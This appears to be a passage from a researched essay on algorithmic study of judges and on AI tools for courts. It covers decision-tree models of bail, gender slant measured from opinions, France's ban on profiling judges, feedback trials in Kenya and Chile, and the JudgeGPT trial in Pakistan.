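*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. (The Chen here is Eric Chen of Duke University.) The magistrates chose between releasing defendants on a promise to return and requiring money. For each magistrate, the researchers found all the small decision trees that fitted the record about as well as the best one. In about 18% of cases, none of the magistrate's trees predicted the ruling. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found in every one a form error, a charge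 from another county or a detail missing from the data, such as how violent an assault was. The reasons magistrates write down may not be their real ones, but this result is still a strong warning against treating unexplained rulings as arbitrary.

The team then dropped the unexplained cases and fitted one tree to each magistrate, with at most five questions before the answer. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, these trees matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. This result is partly circular, because the team had already removed the decisions that such trees couldn't predict. For one magistrate, accuracy rose from 66% with the best tree before the removal to 92% with the new tree.

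Chen and Eagel's forest of 1,000 trees is too complex for anyone to read as a decision rule, while a person can check each step of a five-question tree. Chen worries that a predictable judge has stopped listening, whereas Manchanda and colleagues see a judge following a rule that others can inspect and improve. Which view is right depends on what the rule contains. A tree that relies on previous warrants may reflect the law, but race was also an important variable for some magistrates.

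The Texas team found, as Chen did, that the choice of judge matters. Magistrates ruled the same way on their own similar cases 76% of the time, but agreed with one another on similar cases only about 55% of the time. The 55% is puzzlingly low, because magistrates refused release without money in 82.5% of all the cases, and two magistrates refusing at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The sampled cases were probably not typical of the caseload, so the gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number alone.

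### Using appeals to test judges' attention

Chen's later work uses appeals as a measure of merit outside the judge's own rulings. In his lecture slides, Chen uses a model to predict which asylum decisions will survive an appeal. He calls a reversal a surprise when the model had predicted that the decision would stand. After a surprise reversal, judges grant more asylum and hold more hearing sessions, but some respond much more than others. Chen takes a weak response as a sign of inattention.

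He then asks whether judges refuse the weakest claims first. Suppose two judges each hear 100 comparable claims, and the strongest 50 would succeed on appeal. A lenient judge who refuses the weakest 40 would have none of those refusals overturned. A strict judge who refuses the weakest 80 would have 30 overturned, or 38%. If both judges instead refused claims at random, about half of each judge's refusals would be overturned. So if judges rank claims by merit, applicants refused by lenient judges should win on appeal less often than those refused by strict judges.

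Chen reports this pattern among the more attentive judges but not among the less attentive ones, whose rulings may also depend more on factors such as the weather. He found that New Orleans prosecutors also did not rank defendants by risk. If they had released defendants strictly in order of risk, the harshest prosecutors would have released only low-risk people, but harsh and lenient prosecutors released people with about the same mix of risks.

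This is a better test of indifference than low accuracy because it works even when the database lacks some relevant facts. However, it assumes that appeals measure merit fairly. Only some of the people who lose will appeal, and an applicant with a strong claim but no lawyer may give up. And if the appeals board shares a judge's prejudices, a prejudiced ranking will look careful.

### Gender slant in judges' opinions

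According to Chen's slides, a model can identify a judge's party from written opinions with 75% accuracy. In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) used opinions to measure gender slant, which is how strongly a judge's writing associates men with careers and women with family. This let them test whether gender slant predicts what judges do.

The team used word embeddings, the lists of numbers that also featured in the study of economics training. It made a separate set for each judge from that judge's majority opinions. Subtracting the average for ten female words, such as "she" and "woman", from the average for ten male words gives a direction, g, that runs from female to male. Subtracting family words such as "wife" and "mother" from career words such as "company" and "work" gives a second direction, s. Gender slant is the cosine of the angle between them:

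slant = cos θ = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

A slant of 1 means the two directions coincide, so the judge's language fully matches the stereotype. Zero means no association, and −1 means the reverse of the stereotype. The average was 0.19. Embeddings need a lot of text, so the team could measure only 139 judges, each with at least 1.5 million words, out of the roughly 1,000 who served on these courts between 1890 and 2013.

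Ash and colleagues checked the measure in several ways. A law student compared pairs of opinions that favoured women's rights, and more often found greater empathy for women in those by low-slant judges. Female judges had slant about half a standard deviation lower than male judges. Judges with a daughter also had lower slant than judges with the same number of children but no daughter. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level.

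The main results compare judges one standard deviation apart in slant, within the same court and year:

| Outcome | Change with higher slant | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Voting against women's rights in gender-related cases | +4.1 percentage points | 61% |
| Voting to reverse a female trial judge, relative to a male one | +1.0 point | 18% |
| Assigning the majority opinion to a woman | −1.7 points | 38% |
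| Citing at least one female judge | Lower, but less robust | 38% |

The first effect is a little under a third of the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees. The second is small for any one appeal. In 1,000 appeals, the higher slant would lead to about 10 more reversals for a woman than for a man. But reversals and missed opinions could affect a career if they build up over the years.

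Slant isn't randomly assigned to judges, so high-slant judges may differ in other ways that affect these outcomes. The voting result held after the team adjusted for party, age, religion, law school and other traits. However, high-slant judges also voted more conservatively in divisive cases unrelated to gender, though the difference was smaller, so the measure probably picks up some general conservatism.

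Slant may also reflect the cases a judge heard. A judge who sat when few women had paid jobs would have written about more wives and mothers, whatever the judge's views of women. When the researchers compared only judges who served in similar courts and periods, the effect on votes rose slightly, to 5.2 points. That is reassuring, but the results weren't consistently robust when the researchers included judges with less text.

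The study has one clear advantage over the asylum models, which infer a judge's attitude from the same rulings that the attitude should explain. Ash and colleagues measured the attitude separately and then looked at the rulings, so the rulings could have contradicted their hypothesis.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Nearly all of this research requires knowing which judge decided each case. In March 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Members of the governing party proposed the wording in *Amendement no 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). The same reform made court decisions freely available online.

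Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) traces the ban partly to a 2016 study of French asylum rulings by Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine learning expert. He found that some judges rejected almost every claim while others rejected few, and he set up a website where anyone could compare them. Judges protested that publishing statistics by name pressures them to move towards the average, which threatens their independence.

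Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that label one judge harsher than another or more favourable to women. In another amendment, from the Assemblée nationale, the objection is that such ratings often use too few decisions or fail to account for judges who specialise in one kind of case. A third concern is forum-shopping, in which litigants seek out a favourable court. The law firm McCann FitzGerald says in *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions* that the law is meant to prevent this. Dunn and colleagues propose a tool that would show asylum seekers which court offers the best odds.

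The worry about weak methods is reasonable, since the average judge in the gender slant study had only 27 recorded votes in gender-related cases, too few for a reliable rating. But the ban also applies to careful studies. In the Verfassungsblog article, the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen argue that the ban violates freedom of expression, because it has no exception for research and its wording could cover even traditional commentary that links a doctrine to a particular judge. They also argue that courts gain authority from scrutiny, and that no legal system has an interest in hiding biased judges.

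A January 2018 report to the justice minister, which the Conseil d'Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2021) reprints as exam material, suggested milder remedies: making the algorithms transparent, putting them under flexible public oversight or having an independent body certify them. The report raised the problems of correlation and biased past rulings, and warned that judges who consult the predictions may start to fulfil them.

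With comparable French records, a researcher could probably still build the model that uses only nationality and language, which was 70% accurate on the American data. Adding the judge's identity would risk prosecution, so the researcher could not measure how much an applicant's chances depend on which judge hears the case.

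## Field trials in courts and the proposal for AI that advises judges

France's ban targets models that let outsiders compare judges, but Chen mainly proposes showing predictions to the judges themselves. In *Incremental AI*, Chen (2023) argues that courts should introduce AI in stages. The AI would first help with routine tasks, such as filling in forms, and would comment on a judge's decisions only once the judge was used to it. He contrasts this with software that simply recommends the best decision.

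### Albright's study of bail in Kentucky

Chen doubts such recommendations partly because of a study by Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Albright examined how Kentucky judges decide whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes the state's scoring system, which in 2011 gave each defendant up to 24 points for facts such as past convictions and missed court dates. Judges learned only whether the total meant low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effects of the recommendation and the prediction.

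In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones before and after the law. The recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants but only 9.4 among Black defendants.

Chen concludes that the judges paid selective attention to the algorithm, and that disparities would have been lower if the algorithm had made the decisions. Albright's 2024 figures only partly support him. After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The gap would have been 3.3 points if the recommendation had been followed in every case, which is still larger than the gap of about 1.4 points before the law.

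Albright's newer work also explains the selective attention differently. Chen relied on a 2019 draft, which found that judges overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants (The Intercept, 2020). In the 2024 version, most of the racial difference comes from differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the law. When Albright let the response vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A tool that compares judges only with their own past decisions would leave that kind of gap in place.

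Kentucky also provides little evidence that judges ignore recommendations. In the paper's 2025 version, Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself made judges 30–40% more likely to waive money bail in borderline cases. The suggested reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant commits a crime. A forecast of the judge's own habits doesn't let the judge share blame this way, so it may have less influence.

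Chen has better support in the wider research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review mostly American studies of risk scores and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and researchers know little about when overriding them improves or worsens a decision.

### One asylum case in four stages

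Chen assumes that judges see themselves as moral decision-makers who want to be right. He expects them to take a reminder of their own standards more seriously than an instruction from a machine. The four stages of his proposal appeal in turn to self-image, self-improvement, self-understanding and ego.

Chen and Ramos-Maqueda describe the same stages in a case study for DIME, the World Bank's impact evaluation group, and call the first "Predicted Self". This is a forecast, shown to a judge, of how that judge would normally decide the case on its legally relevant features. In Chen's notation, it is an estimate of f<sub>j</sub>(X), judge j's usual rule applied to the features in X.

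In an invented example, an asylum judge has just granted two claims in a row. The next applicant is a journalist who fled after receiving threats and has a medical report but no police report.

1. **Predicted self.** The software fills in the routine parts of the form and shows that this judge grants about 70% of claims with similar facts. It ignores the weather and the two previous rulings.
2. **Choice monitor.** The judge drafts a refusal. Because the judge has just granted two claims, the software flags a risk of the gambler's fallacy. It asks the judge to look again and lists similar claims that the judge granted.
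3. **Coach.** The judge asks for an explanation. The software shows that the medical report raised the forecast from 45% to 70%. Later it tells the judge whether the decision survived an appeal.
4. **Community of experts.** The software adds what colleagues have decided and what they know. One has heard many claims from the same region and notes that the police there rarely record threats, so the missing report means little.

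The judge may still refuse. The applicant might have contradicted himself at the hearing, and the model would not know.

The choice monitor is harder to build than it sounds because it has to predict which departures from its forecast are errors. A 70% forecast means that the judge normally refuses 30% of such claims, so a monitor that objected to every refusal would interrupt all of those cases even if the judge had made no mistakes. To predict errors, it needs a standard of correctness from outside the judge's own record, such as reversals on appeal.

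DIME gives a project for each stage, but only one of them is a tool for judges:

| Stage | Project | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted self | Website that estimates the chance of asylum | US asylum seekers and their advocates | In development |
| Choice monitor | App that compares a judge's rulings with past rulings and those of peers | Judges | In development |
| Coach | Dashboard of court performance in Chile | Court managers | Randomised trial |
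| Community of experts | Platform for performance data and peer advice in Peru | Mediators at free legal centres | Prototype |

None of the trials described below showed sitting judges a forecast of their own decisions. The nearest evidence in Chen's lecture slides comes from an experiment on the voices of lawyers at the US Supreme Court. Participants wrongly expected masculine-sounding lawyers to win more often, and feedback weakened that belief. This supports the idea that people can correct a bias once they see it, but the participants were guessing outcomes rather than deciding cases.

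### Feedback on delay in Kenya and Chile

The Kenyan trial was about adjournments, which the country's chief justice had named as a major cause of the backlog. *DE JURE (Data and Evidence for Justice Reform)*, a set of slides by Chen, Maqueda and Bhupatiraju from about 2020, describes an algorithm that used daily court records to find the greatest source of delay at each court. The team randomly divided all 124 court stations into three groups. Courts in the first group received a one-page diagnosis with suggested actions. In the second group, both the court and its local Court User Committee received the page, so that people outside the court's management could hold the court to account. The control group received nothing.

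Adjournments fell by about 3 percentage points from a baseline of 18%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the accountability. The fall was largest in adjournments initiated by judges. Three points is about 17% of the baseline, close to the 20% reduction that DIME reports. DIME also attributes a 40% reduction in Senegal to a similar diagnosis sent to the country's chief justice.

The Kenyan figures are early results. If the three groups were equal, each had only about 41 stations, so a few unusual courts could have noticeably shifted the average. The result also does not fit neatly with Chen's theory that judges improve when they reflect on their own record, because the clearest change came when other people could see the record as well.

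In Chile, the team worked with the judiciary's Department of Institutional Development on an online platform that shows case duration, clearance rates and the share of hearings that take place. Court managers received emails, feedback comparing their court with its peers, or both, while a control group received neither. The 2022 working paper on the trial is by Paloma Carrillo, Chen, Ramos-Maqueda and Bernardo Silveira. The table shows the level at which each effect in DIME's summary is statistically significant.

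| Outcome | Emails only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case clearance | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Resolution rate | Not significant | 5% | 1% |
| Hearings that took place | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Scheduling of hearings | 10% | 1% | Not significant |
| Two-year measure of pending cases | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Six of the 15 effects are significant at the 5% level or better, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The messages therefore probably changed something, most clearly the share of hearings that went ahead. But they had no clear effect on case clearance or pending cases, the measures closest to the backlog. The scheduling result is odd, because feedback had a clear effect alone but not when managers received emails too.

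Both trials tested whether feedback on delay and productivity changes how courts run. They did not test whether judges treat similar cases more alike or become less biased.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A much larger trial did give AI to sitting judges, although Chen is not one of its authors. Sultan Mehmood, Christoph Goessmann and Ash reported the results in July 2026. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Before it answers a question, it searches about 128,000 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes and adds the ten most relevant passages to the judge's request. The 1,559 participants were volunteers and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The team randomly assigned them to three arms:

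| Arm | Judges | Extra logins compared with control | Extra prompts compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only (control) | 182 | – | – |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It warned judges about invented citations and encouraged them to use the tool for summarising and improving text. Judges who took it used the tool far more than those who had access but took only the general course, and they asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to spot.

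Pakistan publishes case totals by district, so the team could not compare the output of individual judges. It estimated:

Y<sub>it</sub> = β(Share<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + γ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>t</sub> + controls + ε<sub>it</sub>

Y is the number of cases that district i resolved in year t. Share is the proportion of the district's judges who received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024, and Post is 1 in 2024 and 0 in earlier years. The term γ<sub>i</sub> accounts for lasting differences between districts, and θ<sub>t</sub> accounts for changes that affected the whole country. In a district with the median share, about 20%, the estimate implies 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average.

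That is a surprisingly large effect. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them resolved about 32% more cases, or about 36 more a month, since the average judge in the trial decides 115. Yet judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks, or about 22 a month. One prompt can help with several cases, for instance by producing a template, but it is hard to believe that the tool alone saved so much time.

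The result also provides little evidence about whether the training was necessary, because the court figures end in December 2024 and the control group and the judges with only the general course did not start until February 2025. The evidence that training matters comes from how much judges used the tool rather than how many cases they resolved.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash used several measures to check for a loss of quality. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of the average rate, but this result was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections for multiple tests. Opinions did not become clearly longer, shorter or harder to read, and the team found little evidence of more gender or religious bias in their language. A GPT model also compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons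 for judges with the tool and targeted training, compared with 42% in the control group.

A GPT model may favour prose that another GPT model helped to write, so the team checked the evaluating model's choices against those of two Pakistani lawyers. The lawyers agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, which makes the model a reasonable measure of how well an opinion reads and argues. It does not show whether the rulings were legally correct, and decisions from the higher courts will take years.

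JudgeGPT resembles the support tool in Chen's first stage because it speeds up existing work. It does not learn a judge's habits or point out inconsistencies. But in about a fifth of prompts, users asked it for substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge, which goes further than Chen would like.

### Public acceptance

Chen also helped study whether people would accept AI assistance in court. Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *The rule of law or the rule of robots*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Kenyans. Respondents read short stories in which a human judge made a ruling informed by the legal analysis of a law clerk, who was either a person or an AI. They considered the AI's influence no less legitimate than the human clerk's.

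The public may accept AI advice to judges too easily. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Benjamin Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who considered a decision by an algorithm less fair than one by a human. The difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank. Public approval would therefore not show whether judges were examining the advice or just signing it.

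### Biased histories, defaults and speed

A judge's past decisions may be biased. Suppose a judge has heard equal numbers of equally strong claims from men and women, and has granted 60% of the men's and 40% of the women's. A model that uses gender will forecast a 60% chance of success for a man and 40% for a woman, which makes the unequal treatment look normal. Chen's design leaves gender out, so the model would forecast 50% for both and counter the bias, provided that no other feature reveals the applicant's gender.

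Comparing judges' decisions with predictions based on their own past decisions doesn't help when a judge is too strict with everyone. If colleagues grant half of their claims and one judge grants 10%, the predicted grant rate for that judge will also be about 10%. Chen's answer is the community of experts, which would reveal the difference. But colleagues can share a prejudice, and they may start to copy one another. In India, Chen and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a legal search engine concentrated judges' citations on fewer cases.

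In *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) make a similar but more ambitious proposal. They want algorithms to help people find what they would choose after their most careful thought, with all the available information. A judge's usual decision may be quite different from that choice, especially if the judge usually hurries.

Another objection is that judges may come to accept the forecast without thinking. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. If judges react the same way, they will look least carefully at the cases that seem most routine. Each forecast they accept would then enter their record and make the next forecast more confident. A model trained on earlier rulings could also nudge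 judges back towards old habits after they have learned something, such as when a surprise reversal has made a judge more generous.

Chen replies that the standard is the judge's own and that the judge makes the final decision. The choice monitor is a stronger safeguard, because a court could hide the forecast until the judge had reached a provisional decision. A field trial could compare judges who see the forecast before deciding with judges who see it only afterwards, and measure how often judges in each group change their minds and how often their rulings are upheld on appeal.

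One objection to the trials in Kenya, Chile and Pakistan is that faster courts are not necessarily fairer. An adjournment may be frivolous, but it may also give an applicant time to find a lawyer. Chen can reply that delay also does harm. Chilean courts assign cases to tribunals at random, and in preliminary results from Chen and colleagues, firms' sales a year later were about 10% higher for each unit of the team's measure of tribunal speed. Sales did not differ in the year before the case. They also cite a study by Florence Kondylis and Mattea Stein of a reform in Senegal that gave judges four months to finish pre-trial proceedings. Slow cases had been associated with 8% lower revenue for the firms involved, and the reform halved that loss.

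These results are good evidence that firms benefit from faster courts, but a fast ruling can still be wrong, and the losing side may have no money to appeal. The Kenyan team could check for wrong rulings by having lawyers review a random sample of closed cases from all three groups, without telling them which courts had received the feedback.
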